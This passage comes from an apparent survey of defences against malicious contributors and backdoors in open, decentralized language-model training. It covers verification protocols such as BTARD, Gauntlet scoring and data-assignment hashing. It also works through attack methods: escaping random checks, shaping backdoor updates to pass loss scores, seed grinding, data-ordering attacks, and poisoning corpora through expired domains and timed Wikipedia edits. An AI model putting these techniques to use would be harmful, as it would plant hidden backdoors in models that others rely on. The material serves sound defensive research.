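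Biswas and colleagues tried CHORUS with two models on two datasets. It caught every malicious adapter in every round and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. The average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbors fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Both of its tests were necessary, because in the main setting either one alone missed 8–10% of the malicious adapters. Running both tests made training three to four times slower.

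The comparison method was AlignIns, a leading statistical filter that rejects updates whose direction or pattern of plus and minus signs differs from the others. It rejected 34–37% of honest adapters and missed 3–25% of malicious ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlignIns was designed for a server that sees everyone's updates. Here each organization received only three adapters to compare, and the adapted filter rejected about one of them in nearly every round, whether or not any was malicious. Despite its misses, it kept the average attack success rate below 1.2% in three of the four settings.

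CHORUS has so far been shown to work only against backdoors that cause refusals, and both tests check only for refusals. Detecting a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code would require a different test, so defenders would have to anticipate that kind of backdoor.

Using CHORUS in an open pre-training run would also be difficult because the receiver needs a clean model for comparison. The organizations in the experiment each had their own adapter, but contributors to an open run all share one model. If an attacker has already planted part of a backdoor in it, the comparison model has that part too. The attacker in the main experiments discarded its neighbors' adapters and sent a fully backdoored one each time. Someone who added a small piece of a backdoor to each update would probably be much harder to catch.

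## Catching cheats by recomputing their gradients

Aggregation rules and most filters work by comparing updates with one another. In runs on public data, contributors can instead check an update by repeating the calculation behind it. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that repeating every calculation in a run with 320 workers would require 160 of them to spend all their time duplicating the work of the other 160. Repeating a few calculations at random takes much less computation, but contributors must not be able to tell in advance which ones will be repeated.

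*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* builds a complete protocol, BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), around such spot checks. "All-reduce" means averaging that leaves every participant with the result.

### One step of BTARD

BTARD needs no central server and no trusted participant. It does assume that fewer than half the contributors are malicious and that all of them can read the whole dataset. A public seed determines each contributor's batch, so everyone knows which data the contributor should have used. A step then goes as follows:

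1. Each contributor computes a gradient, cuts it into as many slices as there are contributors, and publishes a hash of every slice.
2. It sends each slice to the contributor responsible for that part of the model, who checks the slice against its hash.
3. Whoever is responsible for a part combines the slices with CenteredClip, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The contributors jointly draw a random number, which determines who will act as validators and whom they will check.
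5. Each validator repeats its target's calculation from the step just finished, instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next one.

The order matters because an attacker who knew a check was coming would behave honestly for that step. When contributors learn whom the validators will check, all the hashes are already public, so nobody can change a gradient unnoticed.

No contributor may control the random number either. Each one picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are published, the contributors reveal their strings and combine them bitwise. The result is unpredictable if even one of them chose at random. The last contributor to reveal could work out the result early and drop out to force a new draw, so the others ban anyone who does this and draw again.

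A contributor could also cheat in the third step by sending back a false result. BTARD detects this by checking that the clipped differences between the submitted values and the result add up to zero, as they should after enough passes of CenteredClip. In the earlier example, contributors submitted 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and −10, and the clipping limit was 0.2. The correct result is 0.3, and the clipped differences from it are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, which add up to zero. If the combiner reported 0.4 instead, the clipped differences would add up to −0.4.

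Publishing all these differences for a large model would use too much bandwidth. So each contributor multiplies its differences by a random vector, generated from the joint number, and publishes only the sum. These sums total zero if the result is right and almost certainly don't if it is wrong. Accomplices can lie about their sums to hide a false result, but the validators check the sums too.

### Accusations and bans

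A validator who gets a different hash from the published one accuses the contributor. Everyone else then repeats the calculation. They ban the accused if the published hash was wrong and the accuser if it was right. An attacker can therefore slow the run with false accusations only until the attacker runs out of identities.

Some violations leave no public evidence, such as when a contributor fails to send a slice to one recipient. The recipient can then remove the offender, but only by also leaving the run. Attackers gain nothing by abusing this rule. If seven of 16 contributors are attackers and one of them uses the rule to remove an honest contributor, six attackers remain among 14 contributors, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

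A malicious validator can safely approve an accomplice's false gradient. But accomplices can't arrange to check each other, so every false gradient has some chance of going to an honest validator.

The check comes one step late, after the false gradient has affected the model. BTARD relies on clipping to limit the damage in each step and on bans to limit the number of damaging steps.

### Letting newcomers in

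A ban doesn't stop an attacker who can return under another name. The basic version of BTARD starts with a fixed list of contributors, who can be removed but not added to. The version for open runs adds a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes like everyone else, but the others leave its gradients out of the average and don't let it act as a validator. It becomes a full member once randomly chosen validators have approved T of its gradients, and a single missing or wrong hash gets it banned.

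This makes it pointless to split one machine between several identities. Suppose an attacker with one GPU registers two newcomers. At each step it picks one at random, computes a real gradient for it, and posts a made-up hash for the other. If T is 10, each newcomer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten checks, so the attacker gains 0.002 trusted identities on average, whereas doing honest work for a single newcomer would have produced one for certain.

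An attacker with enough hardware can still come back. With n contributors and k validators, each contributor is checked about every n/k steps, so probation lasts about T × n/k steps. The attacker can then cheat for about n/k steps before a validator checks it, or somewhat longer if some validators are accomplices. It therefore has to compute roughly T honest steps for each dishonest one.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* recommends making the probation period, T, long enough for the model to recover from one attack before the same attackers can start another. In its tests, a probation of 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery. The paper calls the entry rule a heuristic and offers no proof for it. The rule also fails if attackers control about half of the computing power.

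### Seven attackers among sixteen

In the main experiments, seven of the 16 contributors were malicious. They behaved honestly for at least the first 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them. Malicious validators never accused anyone.

One set of tests trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With strong clipping and one validator per step, accuracy recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough"; recovering from that one required two validators. Strong clipping makes CenteredClip behave more like a median, the kind of rule this attack exploits. Two validators use an eighth of the contributors' computing time.

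The honest contributors usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. This is plausible, since the calculated average time to ban them all is about 37 steps when there is one validator and all seven attack constantly. One validator was enough against every attack when the attackers acted only every tenth step, or when there were only three of them. Starting the attack at step 10,000 made no significant difference.

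The other tests trained ALBERT-large, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on 16 machines with one validator per step. Without attackers, the protocol raised the loss by at most 1.3%. A larger test used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators per step. The contributors banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps. That test covered only two attacks, each run once.

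All of these attacks aimed to disrupt training. Any departure from the prescribed calculation changes the hash, whatever the attacker's goal, so validators should catch someone planting a backdoor just as often. But the experiments measured only accuracy and loss, which would look normal even if part of a backdoor remained in the model after the attacker was banned.

### The odds of escaping

With two validators among 16 contributors, each contributor has a one-in-eight chance of a check at every step. If all validators are honest, 20 dishonest steps escape with probability (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. If seven of the 16 cover for the attacker, the chance of an honest check falls to 1/8 × 9/16, or 7%, and 20 dishonest steps escape about 23% of the time. (The exact figure is nearer 21%, because an attacker can't be its own validator.)

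| Dishonest steps | Chance of escape, all validators honest | Chance of escape, 7 of 16 cover for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 93% |
| 5 | 51% | 69% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 23% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.0002% | 0.07% |

Random checks usually miss a single dishonest step. If updates are simply averaged, that one step can plant a backdoor, because the attacker can greatly enlarge the update. Clipping limits the size of each update, so the attacker has to spread the backdoor over many steps, and each dishonest step adds to the chance of being caught.

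The standard backdoor in the Neurotoxin tests took 40 rounds to plant reliably. With one-in-eight checks, an attacker who needed 40 rounds would finish without a ban 0.5% of the time, or 5.4% with seven accomplices. The percentages are only illustrative because the 40-round figure comes from a small model and a different kind of clipping.

But the attacker can use more than one identity. Each lasts eight dishonest steps on average, so five in succession could supply all 40. Probation makes each identity hard to establish, and honest training between them has time to wear away what the earlier ones planted.

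### Counting on backdoors to fade

The amount of checking needed therefore depends on how quickly backdoors fade. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two effects in a mathematical model. In the model, an owner hands out training one step at a time, each to a single randomly chosen trainer, who is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p.

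In the model, the injection time, s, is the number of malicious steps needed to raise the backdoor's success rate to a chosen threshold. The absorption time, h, is the number of consecutive honest steps for which the rate then stays above that threshold.

The expected wait until the backdoor works depends on what honest steps do to a half-planted one. If they leave it intact, the attackers only need s turns in total, and the expected wait is

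s / p

If one honest step wipes out all progress, they need s turns in a row, and the expected wait is

(1 − pˢ) / (q × pˢ)

Suppose one trainer in ten is malicious and the backdoor needs five bad steps. The first formula gives 50 steps and the second gives 111,110, because the chance of five malicious turns in a row is only 1 in 100,000.

The honest trainers need h + 1 turns in a row to remove the backdoor. If h is 10, this takes 22 steps on average. In the long run, the backdoor is active 68.6% of the time if honest steps preserve partial progress, and 0.02% if they erase that progress.

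The gap is so large that the result depends almost entirely on which assumption is closer to the truth. The experiments on averaging favor the assumption that is better for attackers. Honest contributors took part in every round, and backdoors still built up gradually, which couldn't have happened if any honest work erased all of the attackers' progress.

Seddik and colleagues add a defense in which the owner checks a random tenth of the steps. The checker catches 90% of the bad updates it examines, and each catch reduces the responsible trainer's weight in the random selection of trainers by 20%. They tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with 100 trainers, half of them malicious. Checking reduced the attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.2%, left accuracy on ordinary pictures at about 80%, and added 2.8% to the computing time. However, the experiment only simulated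 the checker, taking its detection rate and running time from an earlier method.

The lower weights must explain most of the improvement, since the checks remove only 9% of malicious updates. But the weights seem unlikely to have fallen fast enough. Each trainer gets roughly 100 turns in 10,000 steps, so the owner would catch a malicious one about six times, reducing its weight to around a quarter. The attackers would then still get about a fifth of the turns. In this setup the backdoor took 28 honest steps in a row to fade, and a streak that long would almost never occur. Perhaps the simulation reduced the whole malicious group's weight after each catch, but an owner could do that only if they knew who belonged to the group.

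The model's assumptions are also a poor fit for open training runs. In the model, an attacker occasionally supplies the entire update for a step. Covenant-72B would always have averaged an attacker's update with honest ones, and the formulas don't cover that case.

The attackers also don't know when training will end. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew could wait and strike just before the end. Organizers of open runs often announce how much text they plan to train on, so contributors can estimate the end date. In the researchers' experiment, two malicious steps were enough to plant the backdoor. If one trainer in ten is malicious, attackers have a 78% chance of getting at least two of the last 28 steps.

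A small image classifier is also a poor guide to how fast backdoors fade in language models. The trigger in the test was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and the backdoor remained effective for 27 honest steps. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps. If removing a backdoor took 1,700 honest steps in a row, attackers could prevent it with very few turns. With one turn in a hundred, they would be absent from only about one in 26 million stretches of that length.

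### Why honest machines disagree

All these calculations assume that a validator can tell a false gradient from a true one. BTARD compares hashes of the gradients, which differ if the gradients differ by even one bit. Honest machines with different GPUs often get different bits, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a machine cheated.

This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format. Adding from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two numbers first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent and rounds to −65,504, so the final answer is 0.

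GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU group the numbers differently. In another of the paper's examples, the same short calculation gave 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Such differences grow during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) kept the software, data order and random seed the same, but models trained on three types of Nvidia GPU still diverged.

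If contributors used different types of GPU, BTARD's validators would accuse honest contributors, and the verdict would depend on which GPUs everyone else owned. The ALBERT tests didn't have this problem because all 16 machines had the same type of GPU.

### Allowing a tolerance

One solution is to accept small differences between gradients. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model. It runs the same training honestly on various GPUs, records how much the gradients differ, and rejects any later result that differs by more. It compares the whole distribution of differences across the gradient, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few parameters.

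The method caught skipped data, outdated gradients, reduced precision and altered data in every test. An attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them failed to change the model's predictions as intended. The same kind of attack got past each of three older methods in at least one test. The method ignores deviations within the limits, so it is safe only if those deviations are harmless.

Badash and colleagues warn that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against attackers. Rounding errors partly cancel over many steps, but a deliberate error in a constant direction, as in "A Little Is Enough," keeps adding up unless honest training undoes it.

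Tolerances also cause false alarms. When Su and colleagues reused their tolerances with different data, settings and GPUs, honest work was rejected 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst. In a BTARD run of 10,000 steps, a contributor with a one-in-eight chance of being checked at each step would face about 1,250 checks. At the average rate, about half the honest contributors would fail at least one, so a single failure couldn't justify a ban.

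A failed check could instead lead to a closer examination. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural-network calculations, sets separate limits for each kind of operation. If two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to one operation and checks only that.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner shouldn't be able to tamper with, to check the gradients. The environment secretly selects training steps, recomputes their gradients and checks that they match the originals within a tolerance. It is much slower than a GPU, so it can only check occasionally. If it checked one step in a hundred, someone who cheated on 40 steps would have a 67% chance of going undetected.

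### Making the bits match

Other methods remove the differences. Srivastava and colleagues calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model, which usually makes the machines' results match. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one machine rounds it up and another down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding, and the checker copies the trainer's choice in these cases.

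This produced identical models on all three types of GPU, for both an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a fine-tuned language model with 117 million. Training took 20–40% longer and checking 30–70% longer. The language model's log took about 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. Covenant-72B contributors each processed about 12 million tokens per round, so at that rate each would need over 400 gigabytes for a round's log. The real figure would be much higher, because a larger model calculates more values for each token.

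The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose how to round in the close cases. The language model had only about 20 of these per step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough freedom to plant a backdoor of the attacker's choice, since the trainer must follow the agreed procedure in everything else, but they say the question needs further study.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. Its software calculates the entries of a matrix in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one by one. With this software, training a 1-billion-parameter language model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4. The software supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while Covenant-72B required at least eight GPUs per contributor.

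Hawkeye leaves the contributor's work unchanged and has the checker imitate the contributor's GPU. It reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia GPUs on a CPU, correct to the last bit. But multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices this way took 41 to 53 seconds, while an A100 running at its rated speed would take less than a millisecond. Badash and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a complete training step.

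| Method | Extra work for the contributor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (Su and colleagues) | Storing checkpoints | Small deliberate errors may pass |
| Logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 20–40% more time | Very large logs |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | 67–374% more time for a 1-billion-parameter model | One GPU and 32-bit numbers only |
| Imitating the GPU (Badash and colleagues) | Almost none | Extremely slow checks |

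The checker could also use the trainer's own machine, which should avoid differences between types of GPU. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a scheme for proving how a model was trained, in which a program running beside the trainer records every update and replays a random sample. With this scheme, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer. The faster version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a deliberately obscured piece of software, which is a strong assumption when an attacker owns the computer.

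### Replaying a whole round

A BTARD validator repeats one gradient calculation. In Covenant-72B, a validator would have to repeat all 30 training steps of a round. Validators would use the same share of computing time, but each check would take 20 minutes.

The validator would also need the contributor's exact starting state. The shared model is available to everyone, but contributors carry other data from round to round. Arun and colleagues note that Adam, a standard optimizer, stores twice as many numbers as the model has parameters. Covenant-72B's contributors also kept the values left over from compression. Together, these come to as much as 864 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters at 32-bit precision. Downloading that much data at one gigabit per second would take almost two hours, nearly six times as long as the round of training.

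These leftovers might also let an attacker escape detection more often than the odds calculated above suggest. Suppose an attacker falsifies its leftovers in one round and then calculates every later round correctly. Compression would release the false values gradually, but a validator repeating any of the later rounds would find nothing wrong. Only a check of the first round would reveal the fraud, and a validator that checks one round in eight would miss it 87.5% of the time. This attack is theoretical, and limiting the size of the leftovers would reduce the risk. Su and colleagues similarly exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored values from the scope of their method.

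Rounding differences accumulate over 30 steps, so a validator may have to tolerate larger mismatches. Su and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their method stopped every attack they tried, even when it compared results only once every 2,000 steps. They ran those tests while fine-tuning existing models. Pre-training may be harder to check, particularly at the beginning, when gradients from honest volunteers tend to differ more.

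Accusations would also take more work to resolve. Under BTARD's rule, all the other contributors would have to spend 20 minutes repeating the disputed round. Verde requires less recomputation. The two parties to the dispute compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first disagree. They then repeat only that part with more frequent checkpoints, narrowing the disagreement to a single step and then to a single operation, which a referee recalculates to determine who was wrong. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the two parties repeat less than 6% of the disputed training, and everyone else can continue training.

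## Assigning each contributor its data by hash

A validator can repeat a contributor's calculation only if it knows which data the contributor used. If contributors choose their own data, a malicious one can pick text that serves the attack, compute the gradient correctly and pass every check. The data therefore has to be assigned by a rule that everyone can apply without being able to influence the result.

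### From a random value to a shard

The organizers first cut the corpus into numbered portions, called shards. In each round a new random value becomes public, and everyone computes

shard = hash(random value, contributor's identity, round number) mod S

where S is the number of shards and "mod S" means the remainder after dividing by S. Here is an example with 1,000 shards and invented hash values:

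| Round | Random value | Contributor | Hash, read as a number | Shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58213 | A | 7,302,418 | 418 |
| 12 | 58213 | B | 1,946,077 | 77 |
| 13 | 90644 | A | 5,518,951 | 951 |

If B trains on shard 418 in round 12, anyone who repeats the hash can see that B should have used shard 77. With 20 contributors and 1,000 shards, at least two contributors get the same shard by chance in about 17% of rounds.

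BTARD, the protocol in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, assigns data by hash. Its contributors already draw a joint random number after every step to pick validators. Hashing that number with a contributor's own number gives the seed for selecting that contributor's next batch, so assigning data takes no extra communication.

### Why identities must come first

The random value must appear only after the list of contributors is final. An identity is usually a cryptographic key, and a computer can generate thousands of keys in a moment. Suppose an attacker wants shard 418, perhaps because it contains web pages that the attacker wrote. If the random value is already public, the attacker can get that shard by seed grinding, which means generating keys and hashing each one until shard 418 comes up. This takes 1,000 tries on average, and the attacker then registers only the key that worked.

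If the whole run used one random value, the attacker could search for a key that gets the shard in two chosen rounds, which would take about a million tries.

When registration closes first, the attacker can't choose its shard. One identity has a 0.1% chance of getting shard 418 in a given round, and ten identities have about a 1% chance. But over 3,700 rounds, roughly the number Covenant-72B had completed when its loss began to level off, a single identity has a 98% chance of getting the shard at least once. Hash assignment still prevents the attacker from choosing when it gets the shard or getting it often.

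If people can join a run at any time, registration never closes, so someone could create an identity to suit the latest random number. BTARD's probation period solves this problem too, because the other participants leave a new identity's gradients out of the average until long after that number has gone out of use.

A real run shows what a rule without a random value looks like. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how volunteers helped to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The volunteers generated answers to problems, and trusted machines computed the updates. To stop volunteers from picking easy problems or ones they had already completed, the organizers selected the problems with

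seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

Validators repeated the selection to check it. But every term in the formula is predictable, so someone who knew the dataset could work out which problems an address would get and choose an address accordingly. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report that anyone did, and the formula prevents a volunteer from choosing problems once it has an address. Adding a random value published after registration would stop volunteers from choosing addresses this way.

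*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a related rule for a single developer that must later prove what it trained on. The seed that sets the data order is a hash of the hashes of all the documents, plus a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Changing one bit of one document changes the order completely. The developer can still do some grinding by trying different numbers, which give about 4.3 billion possible seeds. That is enough to find an order with some one-in-a-million property, but far too few to find one particular order of a large dataset.

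### Why the order matters too

Assigning a shard isn't enough if the contributor can choose the order of its batches. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Batch 1 has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which pulls θ toward 1, and batch 2 has the loss ½(θ + 1)², which pulls it toward −1. Training on batch 1 and then batch 2 takes θ to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, θ ends at 0.25. The later batch has more effect in both cases, even though the data is the same.

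Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the result of N training steps as

θ(end) = θ(start) − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ ∇Lₖ + smaller terms

where η is the learning rate, Lⱼ is the loss on batch j, and ∇²Lⱼ describes how that batch's gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the ones before it, so it depends on the order, and an attacker can choose an order that makes it harmful.

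The attacker ranks the training examples by their loss on its own separate model, then feeds them to the victim model in a harmful order, without altering any example or label. The table shows the best test accuracy that models reached under four such orders.

| What the attacker rearranged | CIFAR-10 pictures | CIFAR-100 pictures | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
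| The order of whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Which examples share a batch | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The image models in the last row reached their best accuracy in the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still only watching, and then fell to about the level of random guessing. Rearranging whole batches was much less reliable. It had no effect on the news classifier, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only about one point when the batches were redrawn at random before each pass.

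A short attack can have lasting effects. In the worst case, a single pass in which every batch contained only one class set the model back for more than 90 further passes.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only clean data. The attacker computes the gradient that examples containing the trigger would produce, then searches the ordinary data for a batch with a similar gradient. On CIFAR-10, training on altered pictures gave an attack success rate above 99%. Using only natural pictures, an attacker who could see the model reached 91% with a flag-like trigger, and one who couldn't see it reached up to 68%. With a trigger of white lines, which altered the pictures just as much, the rates were at most 34% and 18%, compared with about 10% without an attack. Shumailov and colleagues report that similar attacks work on language tasks.

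These attackers controlled all of the victim's data, but a contributor to an open run controls only its own share. In Covenant-72B, that share was 30 batches of 192 text sequences per round. If a contributor had to use each sequence exactly once, it could exploit only the order-dependent term, and honest updates would dilute the result. The danger is probably greater if the contributor can pick the most useful sequences from a larger shard, because it then also controls the first sum.

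The remedy is to have the assigned seed determine the batches and their order as well as the shard. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Choi and colleagues add that a fixed order stops an attacker from designing data to push the model in a chosen direction, because the attacker must choose the data before knowing what the parameters will be when the model trains on it.

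### Assigned, used, and nothing else

Recomputing the hash proves that a shard was assigned to a contributor, but it does not prove that the contributor trained on that shard or that it used no other data.

A model's behavior gives evidence of whether a contributor trained on its assigned data. Choi and colleagues found that language models temporarily memorize recent training text, so their loss drops further on that text than on comparable text they haven't seen. In a model with 124 million parameters, checking 1% of the data was enough to reveal when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. The memorization effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

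No test of this kind can establish the third claim, because the checker doesn't know what other text to look for. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment of training, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% computer code. The memorization test missed both additions, but retraining the segment from its starting checkpoint revealed them, because the resulting parameters were too far from the reported ones.

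Only recomputation tests all three claims, and it does so only for the rounds that validators check. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their combination of tests, which retrains only a few segments, can't yet detect backdoors, because inserting one may take very little data. *PoTS* (2025), a later proposal for checking training steps, makes the same criticism of their method.

### Gauntlet's cheaper test

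Gauntlet, the scoring system in Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, looks for evidence of the second claim without repeating any training. In Templar-1B, a function of a seed, the contributor and the round gave each contributor its own data. A validator then applied the loss score described earlier to a chosen sample of data, D:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

The step size β is smaller than the learning rate because a single update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps often made the loss worse and the rankings less consistent.

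The validator calculates this score twice, once on the contributor's assigned data and once on random data from the rest of the corpus. It then updates a running average μ:

new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped more on the random data. The constant γ determines how slowly old results fade.

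Suppose γ is 0.9 and an honest contributor gets +1 in 80% of its evaluations. Its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A contributor that ignores its assigned data gets +1 about half the time, so its μ stays near zero. One evaluation moves μ by at most 0.2, so a lucky or unlucky result matters little, but a change in behavior takes a while to show.

The random-data scores also determine the contributor's long-term ranking against the others, called its LossRating. The final score is

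PeerScore = μ × LossRating

so a contributor needs both a useful update and signs of having used its own data.

Validators also run quick checks on many more contributors. They multiply a contributor's μ by 0.75 if its update is missing, late or in the wrong format, or if a few sampled parameters show that its model differs from the validator's by more than about three steps. Five failures in a row would reduce μ by 76%.

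Templar-1B ran for 20,000 rounds. In each round, validators fully evaluated five contributors, and the 15 accepted updates each had a weight of 1/15. The baseline script processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, but one H100 could process more in that time.

Covenant-72B used the same test, but the assigned portions could overlap. The organizers had converted the text into tokens in advance, so validators and contributors could be sure they were using identical shards.

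### What the test catches

The test works well against copying. A copied update comes from training on somebody else's data, so it should help no more on the copier's assigned data than on random data. The copier's μ therefore stays near zero, and multiplying it by even an excellent rating gives a result near zero.

The same applies to someone who registers twice and sends one update under both names, since the update fits at most one of the two assignments. The duplicator might get around this by training a single update on half of each assignment. That would probably give it a positive μ under both names, because the test records only the sign of the difference, not its size. Each score would be lower, but the duplicator could be counted twice in the average.

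Idle contributors fail the quick checks if they send nothing. If they send random numbers, they should get poor loss scores.

Lidin and colleagues simulated the rating with three contributors. The rating was clearly higher for one that processed 800,000 tokens per round than for one that processed 400,000, and it was lower for one that had fallen three rounds behind. The simulations didn't include a copier or an attacker.

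They concede that some malicious behavior may escape the scoring, and that one bad update may enter the average before its sender's score falls. The second problem arises partly because validators evaluate only some contributors each round. If 25 contributors are active and validators evaluate five at random, each contributor has an 80% chance of being skipped in a given round and a 33% chance of being skipped five times in a row. Rescaling the updates limits the harm any one of them can do.

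Gauntlet does not test the third claim. Contributors must train on their assigned data, but they may also train on more, and they are rated higher for doing so.

### Could a backdoor pass?

Neither Gauntlet paper tests a backdoor, so the answer has to be worked out from the formulas. For a small step, an update's loss score is approximately β times the inner product of the update and the gradient of the loss on the sample. Suppose an attacker's update is the sum of an honest part and a backdoor part. If the trigger is a secret string, it appears in neither sample, and the attacker can try to shape the backdoor part so that it hardly affects ordinary text. If this works, the backdoor part adds almost nothing to either score. The honest part still helps more on the assigned data, so the sign remains positive.

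Adding a backdoor lowers the attacker's scores slightly, because validators rescale updates and the backdoor part takes up some of the permitted length. Suppose the total length is 1 and the backdoor part has length 0.3, at right angles to the honest part. The honest part then has length √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, so both scores fall by only about 5%. An attacker with a faster machine could make up the difference by processing more text. This calculation ignores compression and Templar-1B's final step of keeping only signs, either of which could weaken or distort the backdoor.

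The closest experiment supports this. Ersoy and colleagues attacked a model divided into stages and barely changed its validation loss, the same kind of measurement that Gauntlet relies on. However, the attack took place during fine-tuning, and individual updates were not scored.

The designers' best reply is probably that Gauntlet makes a backdoor hard to plant, though still possible. The attacker would have to do nearly all of an honest contributor's work, compete for a place in every round, and accept a weight of 1/15 while the other 14 updates wore the backdoor away. Exact recomputation would also have ruled out the improvements to the training script that Templar-1B's organizers invited.

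This reply is stronger for Templar-1B than for Covenant-72B, where competition for places seems to have been mild. Lidin and colleagues report that the average round filled only 16.9 of its 20 places, so an update that scored 5% below its honest equivalent would probably have been accepted in most rounds.

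## Poisoned data and honestly computed gradients

A model can gain a backdoor even if every contributor is honest, because an attacker can poison the data without joining the run. The attacker publishes text that ends up in the shared corpus, and the contributors train the backdoor into the model by following the rules.

### How an honest run learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a public corpus. Each contains a secret string followed by an example of the behavior the attacker wants. The organizers download the corpus, split it into shards and start the run.

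In some round, the hash rule gives a contributor a shard that contains one of these documents, and the contributor trains on the whole shard. Lowering the loss on that document means getting slightly better at predicting what follows the secret string, so the correct gradient for the assigned data partly trains the model to make that prediction.

A validator who repeats the calculation on the same shard gets the same result and approves the update. In BTARD, a contributor who noticed the poisoned document and skipped it would publish a different hash, and the others would ban that contributor.

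Robust aggregation also has little sign of the poisoning to detect. Each update in Covenant-72B summarized 5,760 text sequences, so one planted document would probably change it much less than the ordinary differences between batches do. The next planted document would probably arrive in someone else's update. A rule that follows the majority, such as the median, might still weaken the backdoor, since at most a few contributors see the secret string in any one round. But it would also weaken everything else the model learns from only a few documents, just as the median kept a model from learning the rarer digits.

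Hash assignment spreads the planted documents among honest contributors. If 70 contributors had done equal shares of the work in Covenant-72B, each would have trained on three or four of the 250 planted documents. The attacker doesn't need a GPU or an identity in the run, so the organizers have nobody to ban.

### How planted text enters a corpus

Many studies of data poisoning assume that the attacker can alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two inexpensive ways an outsider could do so.

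One attack exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. They bought a few such domains, served nothing harmful from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. When they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million pictures in a private simulation, the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

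Such a list would also make recomputation less reliable. If a page changed between two downloads, an honest contributor and an honest validator would train on different text for the same shard, and their gradients wouldn't match.

The other way exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit present during copying stays in that copy permanently. At the time of the study, the copying program went through the English articles in a fixed order on the 1st and 20th of each month, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of the edits that volunteers eventually reversed had stayed up for more than an hour.

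From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker far below these levels, but even that could be enough for an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents.

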